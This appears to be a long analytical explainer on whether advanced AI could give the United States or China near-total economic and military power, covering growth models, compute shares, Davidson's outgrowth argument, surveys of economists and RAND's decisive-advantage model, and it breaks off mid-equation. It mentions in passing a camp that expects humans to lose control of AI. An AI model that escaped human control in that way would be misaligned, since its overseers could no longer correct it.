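# Could AI concentrate economic and military power in one country, and what would control by a single actor change?

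## What near-total power would mean, and where the United States and China start

The main question in research on artificial intelligence (AI) and the concentration of power, which spans AI governance, security studies and the economics of growth, is whether one country could gain so much from advanced AI that no combination of others could match it economically or militarily. Discussion centres on the United States and China, which dominate the field. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal counts forty notable AI models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. A related question is whether AI could concentrate power in one person. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and a ruler whose weapons select and attack targets by themselves would need far fewer of them.

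Expert opinion on where AI will lead falls roughly into three camps, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls dominance, extinction and replacement. The dominance camp expects the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The extinction camp expects about the same pace of progress but thinks nobody will keep control of the AI. The replacement camp, which is loosely defined, expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the economic and military order. The question of whether AI could give one country near-total power concerns the dominance camp's reasoning, which assumes that people stay in control of the AI, since no country would win if they lost control.

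### AGI and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do essentially all the economically useful work that people can do. Amadori and colleagues use a looser definition that requires only most tasks. They reserve the term artificial superintelligence for AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain, or even humanity's combined intelligence. The choice of definition matters to an argument about power because much useful work is manual. A system that could do every desk job but no physical one would transform research, but mines, shipyards and power stations would still need human workers until robots could do their jobs. No existing system meets the full definition of AGI. According to Segal, many leaders of the companies that train the most capable models think superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if performance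 keeps rising predictably with model size, data and computing power. Other researchers doubt this.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI, so that each advance speeds up the next. The mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. In the modern version, set out by Amadori and colleagues, the skill and number of human researchers limit the pace of progress today. Once AI systems do the research, that limit disappears, and the systems can work on the limits that remain, for instance by designing faster chips. Whether progress speeds up depends on how long each doubling of AI capability takes compared with the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the last. The doublings then take 12, 9,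 6.75 months and so on, and their sum never exceeds 48 months. Capability would become infinite within four years, which is impossible, so something must break the pattern before then. If each doubling instead takes a fifth longer than the last, because researchers find the easy discoveries first, progress slows down even though AI still helps to improve AI. Nobody has yet measured the ratio between doubling times well enough to know whether progress would speed up or slow down.

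### Four claims that people run together

"China could win the AI race" might mean that China gets a better model six months before anyone else, or that it rules the world. Writers on the subject too easily switch between these meanings and others in between.

One can measure a lead in time or as a ratio of capability, and when progress speeds up, the same lead in time becomes a larger ratio. Suppose a follower is always six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every three months, the leader is four times as capable, and if it doubles every month, 64 times. That is why some people in the dominance camp think a lead of a few months could decide everything during an intelligence explosion, though the same few months mean little today.

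A majority share is more than half of something, and a near-total share is, say, 99% of it. These sound like neighbouring points on a scale, but they aren't. Let s be the leader's share of world output, so that the ratio of its output to everyone else's is s/(1 − s). To get from a starting share s₀ to a target share s₁, the leader must outgrow the rest of the world combined by a factor of

G = [s₁/(1 − s₁)] ÷ [s₀/(1 − s₀)].

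The United States produces about 26% of world output at market prices. To reach half, its output would have to grow by a factor of 2.8 relative to the rest of the world's, and to reach 99%, by a factor of about 280. If it grew 2% a year relative to the rest, it would reach half in about 50 years and 99% in a little under 300. Near-total concentration within a lifetime would therefore require a kind of growth that no large economy has ever had, sustained while other countries fail to join in.

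The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, in technology and otherwise, large enough to allow complete world domination. The definition does not depend on economic output. A state with a third of the world's output would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could reliably disarm everyone else. Even 99% of world output might not be enough if the other 1% included a few submarines carrying nuclear missiles. North Korea's economy does not appear in the International Monetary Fund's country tables, because the country is not a member, but any serious account of who could dominate whom includes its nuclear weapons.

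Bostrom does not specify how much the holder of such an advantage could lose in achieving domination. Amadori and colleagues specify that the holder could neutralise its adversaries quickly and with little or no loss to itself. Some such condition seems necessary, because a government that could conquer the world only by losing half its own cities would hardly count that as an advantage. Economists and security analysts also use weaker notions, such as RAND's decisive economic advantage, in which economic feedback widens a lead until the follower cannot restore the balance.

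### Capacity, intent and who holds the power

All of this concerns what a state could do, which is separate from what it would want to do. The historical record rarely lets anyone tell the two apart. From 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, and it did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union. The reason may have been restraint, but the United States may also have been less able to do so than it looks in hindsight, since its early stockpile was small and the Red Army was very large.

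Even people who expect a decisive strategic advantage disagree about its use. Amadori and colleagues find two plans within the dominance camp. In one, the winner makes its position permanent by stopping all other AI programmes through threats or attacks. In the other, a coalition of democracies aligned with the United States stays ahead, then offers its rivals a share of the benefits and a promise that nobody will interfere in their affairs if they accept limits on AI. Both plans need the same capacity, and either could lead to what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, whether as a tyranny or as a world federation.

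The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026), describes the goals of the latest American national security strategy as military dominance in the Western Hemisphere and deterrence of China in the Indo-Pacific. These aims fall short of world domination, but governments change their aims faster than they lose their arsenals, so a cautious rival plans against what the other side could do. Intent therefore matters less for how rivals behave before one country gains near-total power than for what happens afterwards.

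Concentration of power between countries also differs from concentration within one. A country could produce 99% of the world's output while its courts, firms and voters still checked one another's power, and a dictator can hold total power over a poor country. AI links the two kinds of concentration more closely because so few organisations own the hardware. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

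The American government does not own most of the computers behind the country's computing lead. Segal compares Washington's $3.3 billion for non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024. He also describes a dispute in late 2025 and early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, a leading American AI company, over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk even as the armed forces were using its model in operations in Iran. In China, according to Segal, the Communist Party clearly controls the technology firms, though their interests do not always match its own. National shares add up each country's resources as if a single actor controlled them, but the American government would need to make extensive use of law, money or coercion to gain that control.

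### A share of what?

Whether the United States or China has the larger economy depends on which of two standard measures economists use. The first converts each country's output to dollars at market exchange rates. The second, purchasing power parity, values output at a common set of prices, so a haircut in Chengdu counts for as much as the same haircut in Chicago. The choice greatly changes even the world total, which the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts at $118 trillion for 2025 at market exchange rates and 210 trillion at purchasing power parity.

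The IMF projects 2026 GDP of $31.8 trillion for the United States and $20.7 trillion for China at market prices, or about 26% and 17% of a world total of $123.6 trillion (cited in Коваленко, *World's largest economies in 2026 ranked by GDP*). At purchasing power parity, China leads, with 19.6% of world output in 2025 compared with 14.6% for the United States (IMF, *Statistical Appendix*, 2026). Using the IMF's October 2025 projections, StatisticsTimes (2026) calculates an American lead of $11.2 trillion at market prices and a Chinese lead of 11.7 trillion at purchasing power parity.

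The right measure depends on what a country is paying for. Market prices show what it can buy from abroad, such as chips or oil, while purchasing power shows what it can get done at home with its own workers and materials. Purchasing power is therefore more relevant for a state that wants to build a thousand kilometres of railway or house an army.

Military budgets are subject to the same problem. SIPRI puts American military spending in 2025 at $954 billion and Chinese spending at an estimated $336 billion, a ratio of 2.8 to 1 at market exchange rates. This understates what China's budget buys, partly because Chinese soldiers earn lower wages. SIPRI also puts the Chinese budget at 1.7% of China's output, which implies an economy of just under $20 trillion, while the IMF share implies one of about $41 trillion at purchasing power parity. On average, then, a dollar buys about 2.1 times as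 much in China as in the United States. Adjusting for this gives a rough Chinese budget of $700 billion and cuts the American lead from 2.8 to roughly 1.4. The adjustment is surely too large, since jet engines and imported components are not as cheap in China as local services are, so the real ratio probably lies between the two.

Military spending is also an imperfect measure of force. SIPRI counts military aid in the donor's budget, so American spending fell by 7.5% in 2025 mainly because Washington approved no new money for Ukraine, which did little to weaken American forces themselves. New methods can also provide the same capability for less money, an improvement that budget figures would not show. *The Great AI Game* (Späth 2026) cites a test in which a cell of twenty people, using the Pentagon's AI targeting system, matched the speed and efficiency of the cell of 2,000 that chose targets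 in the 2003 Iraq war. Usable force also depends on distance (the Taiwan Strait is next to China and an ocean away from California), on allies, and on how the enemy can respond.

AI adds a further complication, which matters a great deal for any prediction about shares. Technology that makes a good abundant also tends to make it cheap. Picture a world with output worth 100, of which a leader makes 25 and everyone else makes 75. The leader specialises in goods that AI can produce, and AI multiplies its production by ten. At the old prices it now makes 250 out of 325, or 77% of the world's output. But the old prices won't last with ten times the supply. How far they fall depends on how readily buyers switch towards the leader's goods when these get cheaper. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the leader's production grows by a factor q and the rest of the world stands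 still, the value of its output relative to everyone else's changes by a factor of

q^(1 − 1/σ).

With σ = 1, the exponent is zero. Prices fall in proportion to the rise in quantities, so the leader's share at market prices stays at 25% even though it makes ten times as much. With σ = 2, buyers switch readily to the leader's goods, and its share rises to 51%. With σ = 0.5, buyers have little use for more of those goods, and its share falls to 3%.

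Purchasing power parity does not fix the comparison, because it adjusts for price differences between places, such as a haircut costing more in one country than in another, and here the good has become cheap everywhere. Only a measure that holds prices fixed over time would show the tenfold rise, and the result depends heavily on which year's prices are used.

How much power a country gains by producing more depends on which goods became cheap. If they are films and legal advice, its flat share of world output at market prices is a fair picture of its power, because ten times as many films do not threaten anyone. If they are drones and missile interceptors, the flat share badly understates its power. A forecast that one country will produce "99% of world output" is therefore incomplete without the prices used to calculate it. A country could become militarily overwhelming without ever reaching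 99%, or could reach 99% at some base year's prices mainly by producing software that can't be used as a weapon.

### Where the two countries start

The computing figures in the table come from two counts by Epoch AI. *Geopolitics of AI* gives the share of AI computing power that has ended up in each country since 2022, and *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives ownership at the end of 2025. The electricity and robot figures are weaker evidence because they come from market commentary, Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* and *United States vs China* (2026).

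| Measure | United States | China | Ahead | Source and strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output, market prices, 2026 | 26% | 17% | US | IMF projection via Коваленко; fair |
| World output, purchasing power, 2025 | 14.6% | 19.6% | China | IMF; good |
| Military spending, exchange rates, 2025 | 33% | 12% | US | SIPRI; good for the US, an estimate for China |
| AI computing by location, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | US | Epoch AI; fair, Chinese side uncertain |
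| AI computing by owner, end of 2025 | 71% (five firms alone) | just over 5% | US | Epoch AI and Epoch AI; leaves out smuggled chips |
| Electricity | no share given | over 8 times the US addition to generating capacity in 2025 | China | Heffernan; weak |
| Industrial robots | no share given | leads in installations | China | Heffernan; weak |
| Drone manufacture | no share given | leads in small civilian drones | China | no reliable world count; weak |

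The United States has the advantage in money and chips. Its military spending fell in 2025, but SIPRI's Nan Tian told Asia Pacific Defence Reporter that the drop is likely to be short-lived, with more than $1 trillion already approved for 2026. Over the longer term, though, China's spending has risen for 31 years in a row, and the American share of the world total has declined steadily since 2020. The comparison also depends heavily on whether allies are counted. No single country accounts for a majority of world military spending, but NATO's 32 members, including the United States, together account for 55%, according to SIPRI.

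The American lead over China looks largest in computing, which is also where the Chinese figures are least certain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat counts of Chinese computing as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Smuggling also makes the total harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" into China by the end of 2025, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing, which implies a total near two million. That total excludes computing that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes it and reaches 2.8 million by two independent methods, but says nobody can know the figure within a tight range.

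Measured against the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), these estimates give China a share of 12% or 16%. This is only a rough check, because the dates and methods do not quite match. Segal gives China 15% and the United States 75% for May 2025, based on data on the performance of large chip clusters. China's plausible share thus runs from about 5%, counting what companies openly own, to about 16%, counting what they can use. Even if China's share is 16%, the United States has more than four times as much. The gap may be growing. An investor newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, cites Epoch AI data in which the American share of new computing power rose from just over 60% a year in 2022–2024 to about 78% in the first half of 2026.

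The United States hosts and owns most of the world's AI computing, but it does not currently make most of the chips. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. If that supply stopped, the United States would struggle to replace the chips it has.

China's advantages are in the physical economy, where the evidence is limited. New generating capacity doesn't show how much electricity is actually generated, since a solar farm and a nuclear plant of equal capacity produce very different amounts over a year. Abundant power is also of limited use without chips to run on it. Heffernan estimates that the chips produced since 2025 by Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, can use at most a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. The power advantage would matter more if AI moved out of data centres and into factories, because a country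 that already had power stations and robot makers could turn better software into more goods sooner. Drones are harder to judge because states at war keep their production numbers secret. Chinese firms such as DJI make most of the world's small civilian drones, but neither China nor the United States has the whole drone industry, and Ukraine alone has more than 200 companies involved in making AI-powered drones, according to Späth.

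The largest share in the table is the United States' 72% of computing power, but computing power is an input. Neither country has more than about a third of the world's wealth or military power, the outputs that computing is supposed to produce.

### The claims that must all hold

To get from there to near-total economic and military power in one country, a whole series of things has to go the leader's way.

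1. AI comes to do most of the research that improves AI, and its operators keep control of it.
2. The leader's advantage then grows instead of fading.
3. Followers fail to copy, buy or steal what they need in time.
4. The advantage leaves the data centre and becomes factories, energy and goods, fast enough for the leader to outgrow the rest of the world combined.
5. It also becomes military superiority that the leader can use far from home.
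6. That superiority holds even against states that can retaliate with nuclear weapons.
7. The leader chooses to use its position, acts before its rivals can stop it, and remains a single actor while it does so.

People who accept the conclusion often argue hard for claims 1 and 2 and treat the others as obvious, but claim 3 is already open to question. Späth regards AI as a first-past-the-post contest between the United States and China, but also observes that openly available models keep closing the gap to the best ones within months. It is hard to see how a lead of a few months would decide the contest unless an intelligence explosion makes those months matter. The strength of claim 3 therefore depends on claim 1, and on how fast things move once claim 1 comes true.

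That dependence affects how to combine the odds. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all seven are true is about 21%. At 90% each, it is about 48%. Claims 4 and 5 are much more likely in a world where claims 1 and 2 have come true than they seem today. Someone who estimates each claim separately, based on the present world, and then multiplies the estimates will therefore get a number that is too low.

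Not every bad outcome requires all the claims on the list to be true. A country could come to produce nearly everything through growth alone, while its neighbours remained at peace and kept their missiles, and claims 5 to 7 would not be needed. A breakthrough in missile defence or cyberattack could also give a state a decisive strategic advantage without increasing its share of world output, in which case claim 4 would not be needed. Even good reasons to doubt runaway growth therefore do not rule out the military route.

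## The argument that the largest economy could outgrow all the others

The United States produces 26% of world output. To reach 99%, it would have to outgrow the rest of the world by a factor of about 280. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks something like this could happen without a war. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), he argues that growth after AGI may favour whichever economy is already the largest. He calls the essay speculative, leaves out the possibility that other countries would intervene by force, and is unsure whether the argument succeeds.

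### How a lead in output could widen

Under ordinary growth, a larger economy keeps the same proportional lead. American output is about eight times British output, and if both economies grow by 3% a year, it will still be about eight times as large in a century. Davidson argues that AGI, together with robots able to do physical work, would make the growth rate itself rise. A country today cannot quickly turn its output into more workers, but with AGI it could build chips and robots whose work would pay for more chips and robots.

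*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) describes a similar loop that ran for most of human history, in which more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output. The growth rate of the world economy took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, then only a few hundred to reach 3%. Around 1880, people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they got richer, which broke the loop. Output per head in those countries has grown at a roughly steady 2% a year since about 1900. AI systems could restore the loop by taking the place of the extra people.

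The 2025 essay applies this idea to each country separately, with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t).

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the number of years, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Suppose two blocs start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 0.0005 a year. At first, the larger bloc grows by 3% a year and the smaller by 2%.

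| Years | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share | Larger bloc's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 3% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 7.5% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 30% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 300% |

The smaller bloc never gets poorer, and its output almost triples. Four months after the last row, the denominator for the larger bloc reaches zero and the equation gives infinite output, so it must break down before then. The larger bloc's share passes 99% only when its output is doubling about once a month, which is in the least reliable part of the curve.

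One version of the argument does not rely on infinite growth. In a footnote to *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, Davidson measures the lead in years. At today's 3% growth, an economy 50% larger than its rival is 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, the rival reaches every point on it 14 years after the leader. If growth then levels off at one doubling every two years, the leader ends up seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. That would require extraordinary growth of about 41% a year.

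The loop from output to labour does not produce this result by itself. If robots do all the work, each robot produces a third of its own cost every year, and the owners reinvest half of that, the number of robots grows by a sixth every year, whether there are a thousand or a billion. Large and small economies therefore grow equally fast, and their shares of total output stay fixed. For size to matter, the robots must also improve as the economy grows, through the extra research a larger economy does or what it learns from building more machines. Davidson assumes this, since he adds the new loop to the existing ones. But then the widening of the lead depends on ideas, which other countries can copy, and this is the objection he finds most convincing.

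His historical evidence has a related weakness. Economic growth accelerated over the past 10,000 years in the world as a whole, where inventions crossed borders. China and India had the largest economies for much of that time, but their lead over other countries did not keep growing.

### Trade and the threshold of half

The equation treats each country as if it grew alone. In practice countries trade, so growth rises with the size of the trading bloc rather than of the single country. If the United States stopped trading when it had 25% of world output, the other countries could trade among themselves and grow like a single economy with the remaining 75%. With the same k as before, the American share would fall to 10% within 20 years. Davidson accepts this and sets a higher threshold, under which a country needs more than half of world output before it can refuse to trade with the rest and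 still outgrow them. He doubts that the United States could bargain its way from a quarter to a half, because it would become economically insignificant if the talks failed, while the other countries would not.

A country needs a smaller share of world output to outgrow the others if the rest of the world is divided. A country with 40% of output, facing two blocs with 30% each that did not trade with each other, would grow faster than either. The others could prevent this without an alliance, just by continuing to trade with each other as they do now.

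A coalition of the United States and its allies might already produce more than half of world output. Davidson puts the United States at about 25%, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, the United Kingdom at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%. These add up to 50.5%, so the coalition would fall below half if Australia alone left. He still thinks the scenario is most likely to happen this way, with the United States and its allies extending their current controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

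### Foreign inputs and the fear of being next

Growth needs particular goods, some of which only one country makes, and treating output as a single number hides this. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows. Davidson replies that the loss might be worth accepting. Suppose ending trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of the total would still have more than half, and if its economy later doubled every year, it would soon make up the loss. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a trade deal that kept it ahead.

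This reply works only if the damage is about equal on both sides. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its production and the others lost only one-third of theirs, the leader's share would fall to 43%, below the threshold. Which side would lose more depends on who makes the parts that are hardest to replace, and a growth equation can't determine that.

In the comments on *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, says he thinks a company with superintelligent AI could buy ASML, hack it, or outbid it for its suppliers' parts and build the machines itself in under six months. Davidson replies that ASML has used many years' worth of its suppliers' output, and that it keeps its secrets in people's heads and on computers with no internet connection. ASML could also wait and sell to the follower instead. Both men assume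 a lead of about six months, so a delay of a few months would use up much of it.

Another worry is that once a bloc has outgrown the countries it excluded and made them irrelevant, it could split in the same way. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who sees this coming has a reason not to join the first bloc. Davidson suggests several ways round the problem. People might take the risk, as coup plotters do, or use AI to make binding promises. He puts more weight on a shared ideology, which would give members a reason to exclude outsiders but not each other, and on a government's power to stop part of its own country from breaking away.

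Government power helps only if the winner is a single country, and the coalition he considers most likely has no common government. The allies would also have reason to worry, because the United States would hold 25 of the coalition's 50.5 points. That is almost exactly half of the coalition's output, and about what the United States would need to outgrow its partners next. They would have to trust that American ideology would still include them once the United States no longer needed their help.

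A country would find it hard to act as a single actor, because its firms would profit from selling technology abroad. Davidson therefore also considers whether one company, which can control its own sales, could outgrow the world. He supposes that it has a monopoly on the best AI, acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, such as machines and buildings, and has nine months before a competitor catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company's capital would have to double every month to overtake it in that time. He estimates that capital would double once a year just after AGI, and at that rate the company would need almost nine years. He later decided that the nine months should begin once AI had improved well beyond AGI, which makes the scenario more plausible, though he would still bet against it.

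### The British precedent

No country produces half of world output today, so the argument depends on showing how one could. Davidson cites Britain, whose share of world output, he writes, increased eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is now 1 to 3. If American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio would become 8 to 3, and the United States would produce a little over 70% of world output. With the same relative growth, China, which starts at 1 to 4, would reach two-thirds.

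These starting points seem to mix two measures. A quarter of world output is the American share at market prices, while a fifth is closer to the Chinese share at purchasing power parity. If both are measured at purchasing power parity, the United States starts at 14.6% and China at 19.6%, and the same eightfold rise takes them to 58% and 66%. Both still pass the threshold, but China, rather than the United States, ends with the larger share.

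The eightfold figure needs more caution because the increase took four centuries. According to a footnote in *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. More than half of that period had passed before the Industrial Revolution began. On average, Britain outgrew the rest of the world by only about half a percentage point a year. The analogy therefore cannot show that AI would raise a country's share quickly. That conclusion depends on the disputed claim about accelerating growth.

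Britain's own growth was slow even at the height of the Industrial Revolution. Broadberry's *British Economic Growth and Development* puts it at 0.48% a year per head between 1700 and 1870, enough to make the average person about 2.3 times as productive by the end of the period. In his account, Britain stood out because its economy seldom shrank. By the late nineteenth century other countries had begun to copy its methods, and by the start of the twentieth the United States had a higher income per head. The precedent shows that an industrial leader can multiply its share of world output, but Britain's share peaked far below half, and it then lost its advantage to imitators.

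### A second Great Divergence?

The Great Divergence is historians' name for the period when the economies of industrialising countries outgrew the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will cause a second divergence, but does not answer. The paper deals mainly with AI that does some human tasks, and treats the effects of AGI as generally outside its scope.

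The collected estimates for AI of this limited kind range from about 1% to 45% of extra output, mostly over ten years. If the United States achieved the highest figure and no other country gained anything, its share of world output would rise from 26% to 34%. That would be a large shift by historical standards but still far short of half. The argument that one country could pass half therefore depends on AI much more capable than these studies consider.

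The Council of Economic Advisers also compares countries' current positions in AI. Private AI investment in the United States was about twelve times China's in 2024, although the Council cites an estimate of $56 billion for Chinese public spending on AI in 2025. Countries differ less in the quality of their models than in investment. Seven countries have a model among the world's 200 best, and Israel, the last of the seven, is 11 months behind the United States. Use is even more widely spread, with Americans making up 19% of the traffic to ChatGPT.

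"Dominance" is a stated aim of American policy in the paper, but it means something quite different from outgrowing the world. The Council describes a plan to achieve it through technology exports, and mentions a European commitment to buy $40 billion of American AI chips. Those exports would make the United States richer and keep its companies at the centre of the industry, but they would also build up other countries' productive capacity, which a government trying to follow Davidson's route would want to prevent.

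### Why most economists expect no explosion in growth

Economists who study growth mostly reject the premise that AI will make it accelerate sharply. The best recent evidence of their views is a survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The institute questioned 69 economists, along with AI experts, forecasters with good track records and members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists' median forecast for American growth was 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The median was the same in every group, including employees of AI companies, according to the survey's working paper, which has the same title.

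The economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all industrial work faster than people. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for 2050 was growth of 3.5% a year, with an 80% interval from 1% to 7%. A summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) attributes only 5.2% of the variance in the forecasts to disagreement about AI capabilities. Most of the disagreement seems to be about how an economy would respond to a given level of AI.

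This survey is harder to dismiss than the one available to Davidson in 2021. Every expert in that earlier survey thought it 90% likely that growth per head would average less than 5% a year until 2100, but nobody had asked them to consider advanced AI. The economists in the new survey did consider it, and they raised their forecasts by about one percentage point.

The economists gave Forecasting Research Institute staff several reasons for their forecast. Firms took decades to get the full benefit of electricity and computers. Power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Populations are ageing, trade wars and political instability hold back investment, and no developed economy has ever sustained growth above 10%. These are good reasons to expect a delay, but weaker reasons to expect growth of only 3.5% in 2050. By then, robots would have been able to do nearly all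 factory work for twenty years, leaving time to build the factories.

A more fundamental objection is that the tasks AI cannot do could hold back the whole economy. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises recent models of these "weak links" by Jones and Tonetti. The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks instead of goods. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, so that tasks substitute poorly for one another, and AI does 90% of all work at no cost and in unlimited amounts. Output can then rise at most tenfold if the people doing the remaining 10% carry on as before, or at most a hundredfold if all the displaced workers move into that work.

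Either limit would rule out runaway growth but still allow a period of very fast growth. A tenfold rise over twenty years is growth of 12% a year, and a hundredfold rise is 26%. The growth rate therefore depends largely on how quickly automation spreads to the remaining tasks. In another model described in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. If AI could do every task, as the definition of AGI comes close to requiring, no unautomated tasks would be left to hold back growth, though energy, land and materials would still be limited.

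Some forecasts are far higher than the survey's. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who suggests growth of 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. It also cites a scenario by the economists Korinek and Suh in which full automation over twenty years raises growth from 2% to 18%. The White House paper cites the economist Robin Hanson's figure of 45% annual growth if machines could do all human work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) refers to models in which growth passes 20% once AI can do only 30–40% of economically valuable tasks. That result is hard to reconcile with the weak-link models unless AI takes over the remaining tasks soon afterwards.

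We can use Davidson's fourteen-year lead to turn these numbers into shares of output. If two economies follow the same path fourteen years apart and both eventually grow at a rate of g a year, the leader ends up (1 + g)¹⁴ times as large as the follower.

| Growth rate at which both settle | Whose figure | Leader's final share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | Economists' median, rapid AI progress | 62% |
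| 7% | Top of the economists' 80% interval | 72% |
| 18% | Korinek and Suh | 91% |
| 30% | Aschenbrenner | 98% |
| 45% | Hanson | over 99% |

The leader starts with a 60% share, which barely changes under the economists' median forecast. Near-total concentration requires annual growth well above 10%. All the rows also assume that the follower stays fourteen years behind. In a world growing at 30% a year, the follower would have to ignore its rival's technology for more than a decade.

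### Resources in space

Davidson expects that a country leading through faster growth on Earth would eventually reach the limits of what technology can do, and the followers would then catch up. He therefore adds a second route to a permanent lead, taking resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country able to collect the rest could multiply its output up to a billion times, if it did not run out of materials first. Rivals could not catch up just by copying its machines, because it would already be collecting the sunlight they needed. A country that took 90% of the solar system's resources while it had 90% of world output could keep that share indefinitely.

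Preserving a dominant share is easier than creating one. If a country with 60% of world output takes 60% of the resources in space, its share does not change. To reach 99% by expanding into space, it would need a winner-takes-all contest, in which a modest advantage on Earth is enough to win nearly all the resources there. Davidson calls such a contest plausible but does not try to settle whether it would happen.

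A head start could let one country claim far more of the resources in space than its rival, depending on how fast industry can grow there. Suppose machines in space build copies of themselves and double in number every year, and the leader starts three years before its only rival. The leader will have eight times as many machines, and so 89% of the resources once the two have claimed everything. If the machines double only every five years, the same head start gives it 60%. Nobody has built such machines, so there is no evidence about which growth rate is more realistic.

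The leader would also have to keep latecomers out of space. In the comments on *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo predicts that whoever has the best AI would refuse to sell others the technology to settle space, whatever they offered. Davidson thinks that countries with money could buy it from someone. Other countries would have strong reasons to act early, since a country with most of the Sun's energy could later ignore any promise to respect their independence.

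Such a seizure would also conflict with international law. Davidson presents economic growth as a path to dominance that breaks no international norms, but the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds both the United States and China, forbids any state to appropriate outer space or celestial bodies. Lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers materials a company has already mined, but it is much harder to read the treaty as allowing one country to take nearly all of the Sun's energy.

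## A model of when an AI lead compounds and when it fades

Davidson's equation has no term for copying, although copying is the objection he finds most convincing. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, includes copying in a model of a leader and a follower competing in AI. Several kinds of feedback widen the gap between them, while imitation and catch-up investment narrow it. The model shows whether the gap grows or shrinks under different assumptions.

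A country has a decisive economic advantage when feedback in the economy keeps widening its lead, so that the follower could not realistically restore the balance in time. This depends more on the direction of the gap than on its size, so a country 10% richer than its rival might have such an advantage, while one five times as rich does not if the gap is closing. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, it does not imply that the leader could coerce anyone or would want to.

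### The equations

Sytsma measures each gap as the natural logarithm of a ratio, which turns multiplication into addition. A gap of zero means parity, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much as the follower, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. The gap in income per head is

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz).

Here Δκ is the gap in capital (such as machines and buildings) per person, and Δx is the gap in the quality of technology. Δz is the gap in deployment, which is how much using AI adds to each country's effective workforce. α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3.

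Suppose the leader's technology is twice as good and its wider use of AI makes its workforce effectively 1.5 times as large, while both countries have the same capital per head. The leader's income is then 3^0.7, or about 2.2, times the follower's. Higher returns attract investment, and once the leader has three times as much capital per head, its income is also three times as high. In the "fast capital" version of the model, this investment happens at once, so Δy is Δx + Δz. In the "slow capital" version, capital builds up gradually out of savings.

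Three more equations give the yearly change in the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware (Δh), which covers chips, data centres and energy:

change in Δx = φ + λ_x Δx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

change in Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λ_z Δz − τ × (the amount by which Δz exceeds Δh, if it does)

change in Δh = ψ + μΔy + λ_h Δh

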